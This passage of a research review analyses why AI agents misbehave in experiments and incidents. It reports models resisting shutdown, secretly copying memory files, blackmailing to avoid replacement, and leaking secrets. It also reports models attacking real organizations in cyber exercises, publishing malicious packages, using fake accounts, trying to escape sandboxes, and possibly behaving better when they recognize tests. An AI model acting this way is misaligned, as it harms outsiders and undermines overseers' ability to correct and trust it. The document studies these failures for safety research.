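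It also isn't clear that "ambiguity" fully describes the cause. Palisade's strongest wording stated the priority plainly, yet when Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried Palisade's clarified prompts in their own environment, those prompts worked less well than the ones they had written themselves. Calling a prompt ambiguous only because models disobey it would be circular, but Gemini's reasoning provides some independent evidence of ambiguity. In 33% of the non-compliant runs without a warning, and 89% of the smaller number with one, its reasoning questioned whether the shutdown notice was part of the real challenge. This suggests a related explanation, that the model treats the whole scene as a puzzle.

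An instruction's position can affect how well a model follows it. When Palisade moved the instruction to allow shutdown from the user's message to the system prompt, the models tampered with shutdown more often, even though OpenAI trains its models to give developers' messages priority over users'. Nobody has explained this result. Position can also matter within a run. In Anthropic's replays, reminders worked best at the end of the context.

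Neither group thinks a survival drive is the best explanation, but their results differ. When Palisade told models that they would "never run again" after the shutdown, resistance rose substantially in every model it tested. Rajamanoharan and Nanda told models that someone would wipe and replace them, and saw no resistance. But they added this threat only to the clarified prompt, and a threat may have an effect only when the instructions leave the model room to resist. Testing the threat with the weaker prompts would have shown whether that was so. Palisade also suspected that models recognized the threat it used as fiction.

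The remaining disagreement is mostly about how worrying the behavior is. A commenter on Rajamanoharan and Nanda's post argued that theorists have long predicted that a model would block a shutdown to finish a task, because staying on helps with almost any goal. A reply in defense of the post argued that a goal from the prompt is much safer than one the model carries from one context to another, since a line in the prompt can override it. Both positions fit the data. One clear instruction worked in this environment, but the experiments don't show whether operators could anticipate every such conflict.

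The instructions can't be the whole cause, because models responded differently to the same ones. Grok 3, Claude 4 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus never resisted in Palisade's tests, with or without the instruction to allow shutdown. A direct instruction can also fail. In a 2026 simulation by Lynch and colleagues, an agent running on Gemini 3.1 Pro was told to "comply gracefully" with shutdown, but it backed up its memory files to a public site. When the operator told it to remove them, it made a secret copy. This is one transcript from a deliberate search for bad behavior, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

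### Removing the goal or the threat

Anthropic's 2025 *Agentic Misalignment* experiments gave models access to a fictional company's emails, which revealed that an employee planned to replace the model and was having an affair. Fortune (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash responded with blackmail in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. The researchers emphasized that the models had "only harmless business instructions" (quoted in Zvi, *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*). The prompt gave the model a goal, such as serving American interests, while the emails revealed the threat of replacement and the means to blackmail the employee.

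The researchers then removed the threat or the goal. In the version without a threat, as Lawfare describes it, a company turned against the goal it had given its AI, and an apparent competitor asked the AI for confidential plans. The researchers made clear that the AI would not be replaced for refusing and would gain nothing by leaking. All 16 models leaked documents in at least some runs.

In one version, the prompt gave the model no specific goal, and the emails said that its replacement would have the same priorities. Most models still blackmailed. Some reasoned that replacing them must be bad because they had served the company well. Others doubted that the replacement really had the same priorities. Anthropic suspected that the behavior came from a mixture of a desire for self-preservation, faulty reasoning and suspicion of the setup.

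Aengus Lynch, one of the researchers, concluded that a goal conflict and a threat of replacement are "each sufficient" to cause misaligned behavior. Each is sufficient only alongside the rest of the scenario, including an affair to exploit or a competitor asking for secrets. The experiments also can't show how much of the blackmail came from the goal, because the version without a threat tested for leaks instead of blackmail. Deleting a goal from the prompt also doesn't remove any goals the model acquired in training.

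Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) found in *Teaching Claude Why* that Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research in a related test significantly more often when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude. They suggest that a different name detaches the model from the character its safety training shaped. They attribute the misbehavior largely to gaps in that training.

By 2026, models from different developers behaved very differently in the same scenarios. *From 8B to frontier* (2026) reports misbehavior in 0–1% of runs for three Claude models (Opus 4.7, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6) and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4. This held under every prompt tested, including one saying no human would review the model's actions. DeepSeek V3.2 blackmailed in 94% of runs and leaked secrets in 98%. Safety instructions lowered its misbehavior only to 73%. The small model Qwen 2.5 7B never blackmailed but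 leaked in 49% of runs, so one scenario isn't enough to judge a model.

When a behavior's rate is near zero under every prompt, there is almost nothing to measure in an ablation. The rate may also be low partly because the model recognizes that it is being tested. Lynch and colleagues report that suppressing Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal signs of evaluation awareness raised its blackmail rate in the original scenario from 0% to about 7%.

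### Scoring every part of the context

A long run can contain hundreds of sentences, too many to test with repeated replays. Context attribution methods instead calculate how likely a model was to write the recorded action $a$, given edited versions of the context $C$. The simplest method, leave-one-out, removes each sentence $s$ in turn:

$$\text{LOO}(s)=\log p(a\mid C)-\log p(a\mid C\setminus s)$$

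A high score means that the recorded action is much less likely without the sentence. Scoring $n$ sentences takes $n+1$ forward passes (single runs through the model). Like ordinary deletion, the method misses sentences that can substitute for each other. Suppose the bird agent calls its publishing tool with probability 0.6 if either of two lines is present, and 0.02 if neither is. Removing just one line leaves the probability at 0.6, so both lines score zero.

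ContextCite, a 2024 method, removes many random combinations of sentences and fits a linear model, called a surrogate, to the results:

$$\operatorname{logit}\, p(a\mid C_v)\approx b+\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i v_i$$

Here $v_i$ is 1 if sentence $i$ is kept and 0 if it isn't, $C_v$ is the context that remains, and $w_i$ is the sentence's score. The logit is $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, and the fitting procedure pushes small scores to zero. With the bird agent's two lines, an ordinary fit to all four combinations gives each line a score of about 2.1, so the surrogate detects both. But the surrogate adds their effects, so it predicts a probability of 0.81 when both are present, instead of the true 0.6.

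Qian and colleagues use a hierarchical method that first finds the important parts of a run and then the important sentences within them. They reveal the history one component at a time, such as a user message or a tool result, and calculate each component's gain:

$$g_i=\log p(a\mid C_{\le i})-\log p(a\mid C_{\le i-1})$$

Within a component that has a large gain, they score each sentence by how much the action's probability falls without it ("drop") and how well the sentence supports the action by itself ("hold"):

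$$\text{Drop}(s)=\log p(a\mid C_{\le i})-\log p(a\mid C_{\le i}\setminus s)$$

$$\text{Hold}(s)=\log p(a\mid s)-\log p(a\mid C_{\le i})$$

The final score is the sum of the two. The term for the full context cancels, so the score compares the sentence alone with the rest of the context. The method takes about one pass per component, then two per sentence in the selected components.

In one test, a financial assistant told to be extremely frugal recommended a $1,000 chair. The method traced this to an earlier message in which the user said that an expensive laptop had helped them earn $800. Across eight recorded runs, human annotators had marked the method's top-ranked sentence as important in 94% of cases, compared with 81% for leave-one-out and ContextCite. The difference is small, since these percentages are consistent with 15 and 13 correct out of 16 components. The annotators also chose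 the sentences they found convincing, which may not be the ones that changed the agent's behavior.

This method is likely to undervalue standing instructions. An instruction such as "Answer every critic in public" barely changes the probability of an attack until a critic appears, so the method attributes the increase to the rejection message. The gain formula also starts at the second component, so measuring the effect of a system prompt that opens the run requires a separate baseline, such as an empty context.

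An action can have different sources for its different parts. When an airline agent cancels a booking, a company policy may explain the decision to cancel, while the user's message explains which booking it chose. Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution*, therefore have the investigator ask a specific question, such as which policy governed the action. Their software builds an alternative action that leaves out the part in question and measures how strongly a small open model prefers the recorded action. It asks the model to choose between options A and B, then swaps the labels and averages the two preferences, $M^{(A)}$ and $M^{(B)}$:

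$$J=\tfrac12\left(M^{(A)}+M^{(B)}\right),\qquad w_i=\lVert\nabla_{e_i}J\rVert_1\ \exp\!\left(\frac{\cos(e_i,\hat q)}{\tau}\right)$$

$e_i$ is the list of numbers that represents token $i$, and the gradient $\nabla_{e_i}J$ measures how sensitive the preference is to that token. The exponential gives extra weight to tokens that resemble the question $\hat q$, and $\tau$ controls how much. To score a whole step, the software adds up its tokens' scores and divides by the square root of the number of tokens. One backward pass calculates all the gradients and replaces dozens of separate deletions.

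| Method in the tests by Liu and colleagues | Model passes per question | Seconds per question | Correct source ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | About 41 forward | 9.6–12.9 | 32–45% |
| ContextCite | 64 forward | 9.9–16.0 | 37–42% |
| Query-conditioned, one small model | 2 forward, 1 backward | 2.1–2.8 | 38–57% |
| Query-conditioned, three small models | 6 forward, 3 backward, plus a language model to settle disagreements | 7.4 | 64.5% |
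| Claude Sonnet 4.6 reading the trace | Not reported | 14.1 | 60.4% |

The ranges cover three small models. With one of them, Qwen3.5-2B, leave-one-out ranked the correct source first more often than the new method did. The older methods were also at a disadvantage because they can't take the question into account. Even the best system missed the correct source in more than a third of cases.

The new method never runs the agent's own model, so it can examine an agent whose weights are private, but it can't establish what caused that model to act. Liu and colleagues say their task is to find the visible basis of an action in the history, not to explain the model's internal computation.

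Leave-one-out, ContextCite and the method of Qian and colleagues also score the exact text of the recorded action. Deleting a line could make the bird agent's original article far less likely, even if the agent remains just as likely to accuse the volunteer in other words. An investigator can use the scores to choose which lines to test, but still has to delete them, replay the run and count the accusations.

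## Testing the part played by the environment

An environment affects an agent's behavior through what the agent reads and what its actions can reach. In the bird-database case, a forum page accusing the volunteer could give the agent the idea of attacking her, while a public blog gives it somewhere to do so. An investigator can test the page's influence by editing it and replaying the run. To test the blog's influence, the investigator can block the agent's access to it and count how often the agent still tries to post there or looks for somewhere else to post.

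The most detailed tests of this kind followed a series of accidents in 2026, when models attacked real organizations during cybersecurity exercises.

### The accidents

The exercises were capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data (the flag). The models ran without the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks and could reach the real internet. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) attributes this access to a misconfiguration in Anthropic's exercises and to a deliberate choice in those of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI).

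| Model and tester | Complication in the exercise | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic | A document named a software package that nobody had published yet | Published a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the main public library of Python software |
| Internal research model, Anthropic | The target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours | Searched nearby addresses and broke into an outside organization's system |
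| Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic | A real company had almost the same name as the fictional target | Downloaded the company's user records and deleted an account |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic | The model accidentally cut off its own target, and the command for giving up failed | Broke into an outside system and read someone's personal information |
| Claude Mythos 5, AISI | In some runs, a faulty prompt implied that the task had no legitimate solution | Submitted malicious code to an open-source project and used fake accounts to press for its approval |

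Fifteen outside systems installed the PyPI package, and Mythos 5 used credentials that one of them leaked to enter a security company's database. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security firms that install new packages to check them. In AISI's case, a human maintainer rejected the malicious code.

Anthropic's four incidents came from seven runs, each with about 10 to 34 hours of active work. Every prompt included a false statement that the model had no internet access, and none listed the systems it was allowed to attack. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs by seven models. In 10 of those runs, the model took unsanctioned actions against real people or organizations. Nine were among Mythos 5's 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The other was one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35 runs.

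In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models repeatedly wrote in their reasoning that the internet was a simulation. By September, it had replayed the runs and changed its mind. It now thinks the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and acted recklessly. It also regrets relying on the models' statements about what they believed.

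### Whether the evidence was misleading

If real systems had looked fake, the environment would explain much of what the models did. Anthropic tested this by showing each tool result from Mythos 5's run, by itself, to a fresh copy of the model. The copies judged that 79% of the results came from real systems. In its reasoning during the run, Mythos 5 clearly treated new evidence as real after only 1% of its actions, described it as part of a simulation after 72%, and did not address whether it was real after the other 27%.

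So copies with the same weights could recognize the evidence, and something in the context kept Mythos 5 from doing so. Anthropic points to the model's commitment to a plan it had already begun. But the copies also didn't see the original prompt, with its false statement about internet access. A model that believes this statement has a reason to treat any website it reaches as fake. None of the replays Anthropic describes removes the statement, so we don't know how much it contributed. The statement probably isn't the whole explanation, because Mythos 5 still called the people it attacked "personas" when AISI had opened the internet on purpose.

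The research model's surroundings were more confusing. Some of the evidence did suggest a simulation, such as the absence of a well-known public storage folder and implausibly fast replies. The model spent about 50,000 tokens trying to work out whether the internet was real. It took 31% of the evidence as a sign that it was, compared with 66% for a fresh copy that saw the same items one at a time. When Anthropic replayed this stretch, the model concluded in 75% of the replays that the internet was simulated, so its original mistake wasn't a fluke.

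### Making the target look more real

Anthropic then changed the evidence Mythos 5 saw. It branched the run at action 58, when the model was exploring what it could reach, and at action 67, when it was about to commit to publishing the malicious package. In each branch, Anthropic altered a tool result or added a new one, for example with certificate details that looked real or fake, and let the model take five more turns.

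When signs of a real system were added at action 67, the model wrote that its target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%. It had clearly registered the signs, but it behaved much as before. It acted outside the exercise in about 45% of replays from this point, whether the evidence looked real, looked fake or was left unedited. In replays from action 58, it did so 74–89% of the time, again with no clear difference between the versions.

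Mythos 5 could say that its target might be real without believing that it was, so carrying on doesn't show that it didn't care whether the target was real. In one replay, the model wrote that the site looked real "or a very complete simulation" and continued. The researchers also extended some replays with a question about whether the model's actions might affect real people or systems. The model acknowledged that they might 17% of the time after signs of a real system and 10% of the time without them, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

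A stronger edit supports this more cautious reading. The researchers added a line to the tool result stating that the site was a "live host on the public internet" and not a replica. Mythos 5 then never tried to publish the package by the original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated place to publish it instead. So the model could hold back when it had no reason to doubt that the site was real, but ordinary signs such as certificates left it enough doubt to continue. Tool results from real servers don't normally include such a line, so the model may also have taken it as a hint from the organizers about what was allowed.

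### Why the research model stopped

The research model ended its attack after it recognized a real company's name at action 1,238 and declared the company out of scope. Anthropic replayed the run from that point to see whether this restraint was typical.

| Edit to the run | Replays in which the model stopped within ten actions |
|---|---|
| None | 5.5% |
| Company name or other details changed to look fake | 0% |
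| Neutral statement added to the model's reasoning | 14% |
| Statement that the internet is simulated added to its reasoning | 0% |
| Statement that the situation is real added to its reasoning | 100% |

The real name raised the rate only slightly, from 0% to 5.5%. But if the model truly never stops without such details, they were a cause of every stop that did occur, including the one in the original run, even though they rarely lead to a stop. In the formula for the probability of causation, $p_0$ is then zero, so $PC$ is 100%.

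The model always stopped once a statement that its target was real had been placed in its reasoning. That statement is not part of the environment, but the result helps explain why the company's name had a weak effect, because the name rarely led the model to think the target was real.

In another set of replays, Anthropic gave the model only unambiguous evidence that the internet was real. The model never attacked the real targets, but it always searched for simulated ones that might hold the flag. The researchers suspected that it kept searching because it had no way to abandon the task. They added an instruction saying that the model could end the task with a command if a failure in the environment had made it impossible. The model had to give a valid reason and would face no penalty.

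When the model was replayed from the point where it discovered that its target had gone, it gave up within four turns every time. From the later point where it was debating whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns only 40% of the time. This is good evidence that being stuck with an impossible task helped cause the attack. It doesn't show which part of the new instruction mattered, because besides offering the command, the instruction described the kind of failure that had just happened and promised no penalty for quitting. Anthropic could separate these effects by offering the command without the promise, or the promise without the description.

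After the early version of Opus 4.6 cut off its own target, it tried to abort the task, but a fault in Anthropic's software made the command fail. It tried to give up seven more times during the run. A working command might well have prevented the incident, but Anthropic hasn't replayed it.

### Permission instead of realism

Opus 4.7 recognized that the company it attacked was real, but assumed that the company had agreed to take part because its site was reachable from the exercise and shared the fictional target's name. Anthropic therefore tested signs that the site was real separately from signs that the attack was unauthorized.

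| Edit to the run | Only read pages or user data | Changed data, tried to bypass a login or scanned the site | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.9% | 20.8% | 69% |
| Registration record for a business that is years old | 50.0% | 16.7% | 67% |
| Banner on the site saying that access is not permitted | 20.8% | 2.1% | 23% |
| Note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% | 0% | 0% |

These percentages are consistent with 48 replays of each version. If that number is right, the banner lowered the total by between 28 and 64 percentage points, a large effect even at the low end. The registration record could have lowered the total by as much as 21 points or raised it by as much as 17, so the direction of its effect is unclear. The record also supported something Opus 4.7 already believed, so the comparison can't show how the model would respond to such evidence if it were in doubt.

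The banner is part of the environment, and the operator's note is an instruction. Both worked, which suggests that Opus 4.7's attack depended on a mistaken belief about permission that either source could correct. But when Anthropic replayed key moments without these edits, the model questioned who owned the site or whether it had authorization in only 1.5% of them.

### Editing what the agent remembers

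Järviniemi and colleagues at AISI edited the agent's notes rather than its latest tool results. They changed a compaction summary written just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, then let the model continue with simulated tools.

The researchers prepared 16 edits that each made it clearer that the project's maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. Some removed details that Mythos 5 had cited as evidence of a connection. Others stated outright that the maintainer was out of scope, that the attack would affect real people, or that it wouldn't lead to the flag. The researchers ran 25 replays with each even number of edits from 0 to 16, choosing the edits at random.

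Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 replays with the full set of edits, so the true rate is very probably above 88%. Järviniemi and colleagues then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK," which also told the model to undo anything it had already done to the maintainer. The model still attacked in 3 of 25 replays, or 12%, and the true rate could be from about 3% to 31%. Both counts include preparing, attempting or completing an attack.

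The prohibition was therefore far more effective than the 16 edits, even though one edit already described the maintainer as out of scope. This may be because the edited summaries kept the model's own ranked list of next steps, which still included submitting the malicious code and so contradicted the edits. A model that works from its notes may follow the plan and discount the corrections around it. Repeating the test with the attack also deleted from the list would show how much of the persistence came from the plan.

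The experiment also doesn't test one possible cause of the original attack. The summary Mythos 5 worked from used words such as "persona" and "sim" for real people and services. Järviniemi and colleagues replaced these with neutral terms in every version, including the one with none of the 16 edits. The attacks continued anyway, so the misleading words weren't necessary. They may still have made the original attack more likely, but only a comparison with the unaltered summary could show that.

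### When a model's answers and actions disagree

Järviniemi and colleagues also gave Mythos 5 the same edited summaries and asked it about the attack instead of letting it continue. With about four edits, it answered more often than not that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. Its answers improved further with more edits, but when allowed to continue, it attacked just as often.

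The answers and the actions came from separate replays, so no single run shows the model calling the attack harmful and then attacking. This hardly matters for Mythos 5, because it attacked in every replay with the full set of edits, whatever it would have answered. It matters more for a model that attacks less often. If a model calls the attack harmful in 60% of one set of replays and attacks in 60% of another, it might do both in as few as 20% of runs.

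The size of the gap also depends on what the researchers asked. Six of seven models attacked in circumstances where they said the attack would harm a real person, but just three showed a clear gap when asked only whether the maintainer was real.

A simple explanation is that the question brings up harm that the model would not otherwise have considered. Depending on the model, only 11–57% of the attacking runs included explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. But raising the issue may not change what a model does. Anthropic asked its research model whether it would continue if it were certain its target was real. In 225 of 300 answers it said it would not, and in 210 of those it carried on anyway, usually arguing that its targets were simulated or narrowing what it planned to do.

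Asking an agent about its environment therefore can't replace testing how it acts there. An investigator who had only questioned Mythos 5 would have concluded that a few corrections to its notes were enough.

### The effect of the agent's own earlier turns

As a run goes on, the agent's own text makes up more of the context. This can look like an effect of the environment, because the agent's responses to its surroundings change over time. To test for it, Anthropic added a user message to Mythos 5's run with a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. It then varied how many of the model's turns came between the reminder and the start of the replay.

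| Model turns after the reminder | Replays in which Mythos 5 stopped |
|---|---|
| No reminder | 0% |
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |

Anthropic suspects a "momentum effect," in which a model keeps doing something mainly because it is already doing it. The researchers found the same pattern in the research model and Opus 4.7.

Two other explanations are possible. First, the reminder also moves further from the end of the context, and models may give more weight to recent text. Anthropic could test this by placing harmless text of the same length after the reminder. Second, if the turns after the reminder are the recorded ones, Mythos 5 wrote them without having seen the reminder. The edited history then shows a model ignoring an order up to three times, which could make Mythos 5 more likely to ignore it again.

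That would also change what the 40% means for an operator. In live runs, a model that receives the reminder would stop at once about 90% of the time, and only the remaining runs would produce a history like the one in the last row. A reminder given before the agent begins to misbehave may have a different effect, since these replays all started close to harmful actions.

AISI's replays are separate evidence that a model's own turns can change how it sees its situation. Järviniemi and colleagues took the 25 replays with all 16 edits and asked Mythos 5 about the maintainer after every turn. The longer it had spent on the attack, the more often it answered that the maintainer was simulated and that the attack would help it solve the challenge.

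New evidence from the environment could have explained why the belief in a connection between the maintainer and the exercise grew stronger, so the researchers had Claude Opus 5 review the tool results without the model's reasoning. It judged that the results pointed away from a connection in 18 replays, toward one in a single replay, and neither way in six. The belief was therefore growing even though the tool results mostly pointed against it. However, Opus 5 had also written the simulated tool results, so a different judge would have been a better check.

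### What made the attacks possible and what made them likely

A condition can make a harm possible without making an agent any more inclined to cause it. For attacks on outsiders, we can separate the two:

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{attempt}) \times P(\text{success} \mid \text{attempt})$$

A condition that makes harm possible raises the second term from zero. One that makes it likely mainly raises the first.

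Open internet access made the attacks possible. Anthropic believes that none of its incidents would have happened if the exercises had been isolated as intended. But access alone was clearly not enough, because all 122 of AISI's runs had open internet access and AISI found unsanctioned actions in only 10. Anthropic's larger search of about 481 million transcripts found no further incidents of similar severity, but it is weaker evidence on this point than it seems, because only about 9.2 million of the transcripts showed signs of internet access.

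Closing the connection would protect outsiders without necessarily changing the model's behavior. Anthropic built simulated exercises that could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope, and Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs. That figure probably overstates the risk, because another model was trying to provoke bad behavior and because Mythos 5 correctly described its surroundings as fake. The runs still show that the model will attempt such attacks when no real target is available.

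An open connection can make attempts more likely, as well as making them possible. In that run, the misconfiguration let Opus 4.7 reach a company's site, and the model used the connection partly because it took this access as a sign that the company was part of the exercise.

The lack of safeguards also made harm possible. Anthropic tested the recorded actions against auto mode, a feature of its coding agent that checks each proposed action before it runs. Auto mode would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions, 55% of Opus 4.7's during its attack and 7% of the research model's. In a few replays that continued after a block, Opus 4.7 generally left the real target alone, so auto mode could have changed its behavior as well as blocking individual actions. Mythos 5 often tried a similar action and was blocked again.

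AISI also notes that nobody had told its agents to avoid attacking people over the internet. This omission seems to have mattered, since explicit prohibitions in the replays stopped Opus 4.7 completely and Mythos 5 most of the time. The system prompt also included the line "Don't give up if your first approach doesn't work," which is ordinary advice for a hard puzzle. AISI hasn't tested how much that line contributed.

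AISI's remaining explanation is that the task was hard and sometimes misconfigured. In a number of runs, the prompt led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the intended scope. AISI suspects that near-impossible tasks make models more likely to break rules, which fits what the research model did when it could quit. But AISI adds that in some runs the agent attacked outsiders even though it had the instructions needed to solve the task properly.

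These runs show that the behavior can occur without a broken task, but the fault may still have made it more likely. Testing that requires knowing how many runs had the fault and how many didn't. Suppose 20 of Mythos 5's 43 runs had the faulty prompt. If seven of the nine bad runs were among those 20, the rates would be 35% with the fault and 9% without it, and the fault would be a major cause despite the two exceptions. If four were among them, the rates would be 20% and 22%, with no sign that the fault mattered.

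Even those counts would leave some doubt, because AISI didn't assign the faulty prompt at random. It was comparing two simulated networks, and if the fault was more common in the harder one, that network's difficulty could explain the difference. An agent can also act as if a task has no valid solution after spending hours failing to find one. The cleanest test would give the same model the same network, with and without a working solution, and change nothing else in the prompt.

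AISI (2026) argues that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. That is the right standard for protecting outsiders, and AISI no longer allows internet access by default. But that standard doesn't explain why Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the ten bad runs when other models had the same open connection.

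## Testing the part played by the weights

An investigator can remove an agent's system prompt or internet connection and still have an agent to observe, but there is no agent without weights, so the only way to test their influence is to swap in different ones. AISI's cybersecurity exercises did this incidentally, because seven models attempted them. Mythos 5 made 43 of the 122 runs and had nine of the ten that went wrong. If every run had been equally likely to go wrong, it would have had nine or more of the bad runs only about once in 3,000 times.

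This doesn't prove that the weights were responsible, because the models may not have been tested under the same conditions. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), ten of Mythos 5's runs had faulty instructions that forbade using the network needed for the intended solution. If the other models received those instructions less often, the prompt could explain part of the difference.

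### Choosing a model to compare with

A model-swap test gives two models the same prompts, tools and surroundings, so that only the weights differ. If $\theta$ is the agent's weights and $\theta'$ is the reference, the effect on an action $a$ is:

$$\text{effect}=E_c\left[\,p(a\mid c;\theta)-p(a\mid c;\theta')\,\right]$$

The result is an average over the contexts $c$ that the investigator tests, so it depends on those contexts as well as on the reference. Suppose the bird-database agent accuses the volunteer in 60% of replays, a second model does so in 10% and a third in 58%. The agent's weights added 50 percentage points compared with the second model but only 2 compared with the third. An operator who could have used the second model has good reason to care about the comparison with that model. A developer who wants to know what went wrong in training needs to compare the agent's model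 with a more closely related one.

| Reference | What differs | What a difference in behavior can show |
|---|---|---|
| An earlier checkpoint (a copy of the weights saved during training) | The training between the two copies | Whether the behavior grew or shrank over that period |
| A sibling trained from the same checkpoint | The data or tasks that the developer changed | The effect of that change, mixed with random variation between training runs |
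| An older or newer model from the same developer | Often the size, the data and much of the training | Whether the developer's other models share the behavior |
| Another developer's model | Almost everything | Whether the situation alone would lead most models to do it |

Outsiders can usually make only the last two comparisons. Even if every available model misbehaves, the weights may still be the cause, because developers train on similar text and tasks and can introduce the same flaw.

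Swapping one model for another often changes more than the weights. Models differ in how much text they can handle, and their developers offer different settings. In tests by Järviniemi and colleagues, Opus 4.8 reasoned for so long that it ran out of context in 153 of 200 runs, which probably lowered its attack rate. GPT-5.5 used a different reasoning setting from the other models.

### Putting other models into the recorded runs

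Anthropic replayed three of its incidents from just before the model did something harmful and had nine Claude models take the next turn. The table covers some of the nine and gives the share of replays in which each held back.

| Model taking the turn | Mythos 5's run | Research model's run | Opus 4.7's run |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model that made the original run | 23% | Near 0% | 17% |
| Opus 4.8 | 80% | 22–27% | 47–49% |
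| Opus 5 | 100% | Near 0% | 47–49% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 85% | 75% | 82% |

In Mythos 5's run, every other model held back more than half the time, so the situation didn't make the attack inevitable. Opus 5 always held back in that run but almost never held back in the research model's run, so a ranking of models from one incident may not apply to another.

The design is also biased against the original models, since Anthropic replayed these runs because those models had misbehaved in them. If Opus 5 had caused an incident, the table would include that incident too. Anthropic's summer 2026 simulations of models from six developers have a similar weakness. They came from a search for misbehavior, so the rates may partly reflect which model the researchers were using when they found each scenario.

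A single turn is also weak evidence of what a model would do next. When Anthropic let each model take up to ten actions from the point where the research model recognized a real company, Mythos 5.1 stopped in about 14% of replays, the research model in 5.5%, and Mythos 5 in less than 1%. The other six models never stopped.

### Giving each model a fresh start

If each model starts on a new task, it doesn't have to continue another model's attack. Anthropic tested eight Claude models on its simulated exercises that had no permitted solution. Over 150 runs, it counted how often a model did something severely harmful, such as faking an identity, planting a backdoor or breaking into an outsider's system.

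Järviniemi and colleagues wrote 100 scenarios in which a model attempts a hacking challenge with a clearly specified target. Each scenario began with a summary of earlier failed attempts. The researchers counted how often the model tried to deliver malicious code to someone unconnected with the challenge, such as the maintainer of an open-source project.

| Model | Severe harm in Anthropic's exercises | Attempted delivery in AISI's scenarios | AISI runs |
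|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 60% | 500 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Not tested | 32% | 300 |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 8% | 200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Not tested | 7% | 500 |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 1% | 500 |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0.3% | 300 |
| Opus 5.5 | Not tested | 0% | 300 |
| GPT-5.5 | Not tested | 0% | 500 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | Not tested | – |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | Not tested | – |
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | Not tested | – |
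| Sonnet 5 | 12% | Not tested | – |

Mythos 5 had by far the highest rate in both tests. This is good evidence that its weights made it unusually likely to attack outsiders in this kind of exercise, although both groups used versions of the same automated auditing tool, so the tool's flaws could have affected both results.

The evidence that Claude models are steadily improving is weaker. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 look much better than Mythos 5, but they caused severe harm somewhat more often than the older Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic warns against reading much into the exact ranking, because the results depend on how the auditor works.

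Mythos 5.1's rates of 33% and 0.3% can both be correct, because Anthropic counted several kinds of harm and had its auditor try to provoke them, while the AISI figure covers only the last stage of one kind of attack.

Two models can also show a behavior at the same rate for different reasons. Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code. Opus 5.5's reasoning mostly described an attack as harmful or out of scope, while GPT-5.5's mostly cited practical obstacles. A more capable model with GPT-5.5's inclinations might well have attacked. This may partly explain why attack rates rose from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

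Mythos 5 did not stand out in every test. Before its release, Anthropic judged its behavior roughly comparable to Opus 4.8's, though that assessment didn't include an exercise that gave mixed signs of whether it was real or simulated and had no solution within its scope. In a separate test, Mythos 5 tried to get out of a sandbox during ordinary coding work in 59% of runs. Anthropic calls it the model most likely to do this, but Anthropic's own chart shows Sonnet 4.6 at 70%.

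### Better training or better recognition of tests

Something in the weights changed between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1, but the lower attack rate alone doesn't show what. Anthropic thinks improved training tasks taught its newer models to behave better. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't rule out that the newer models mainly got better at recognizing alignment tests, which check whether models do what their developers intend.

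The AISI researchers had good reason for this doubt. Mythos 5's reasoning mentioned a possible alignment test in only 2% of its runs, while the newer Claude models' reasoning did so much more often. But when asked afterward about the purpose of the task, Mythos 5 identified an alignment test in 45% of its answers. After reading transcripts from their replays of the original incident, the researchers also thought that evaluation awareness might partly explain why Opus 5.5 never attacked.

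Recognizing a simulation can instead make a model attack more freely. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of their main replay results because it was so suspicious of simulations, but they kept it in the 100 scenarios, so its 32% there is hard to interpret. They point out that its attacks broke the rules of the task even if the environment was simulated. GPT-6 Astra also reasoned about possible real-world harm in 99% of the runs in which it attacked, compared with 40% for Mythos 5.

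How much bad behavior could evaluation awareness hide? Suppose a model recognizes the test in a share $s$ of its runs and never attacks in those. If it attacks in a share $u$ of the other runs, its overall attack rate is:

$$r=(1-s)\,u$$

For Mythos 5.1, $r$ is 0.3%. If it recognized the test in 90% of runs, it would have attacked in 3% of the rest, still far below Mythos 5's 60%. For its attack rate in the remaining runs to be 60%, it would have to recognize the test in 99.5% of runs. Opus 5 would have to do so in about 98%.

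This makes it less likely that test awareness explains the whole improvement, but doesn't rule that out, because a model can recognize a test without mentioning it. The runs in which the model doesn't suspect a test may also be the ones in which it had little reason to attack, so they may not show what an unsuspecting model would do if it had a stronger reason to.

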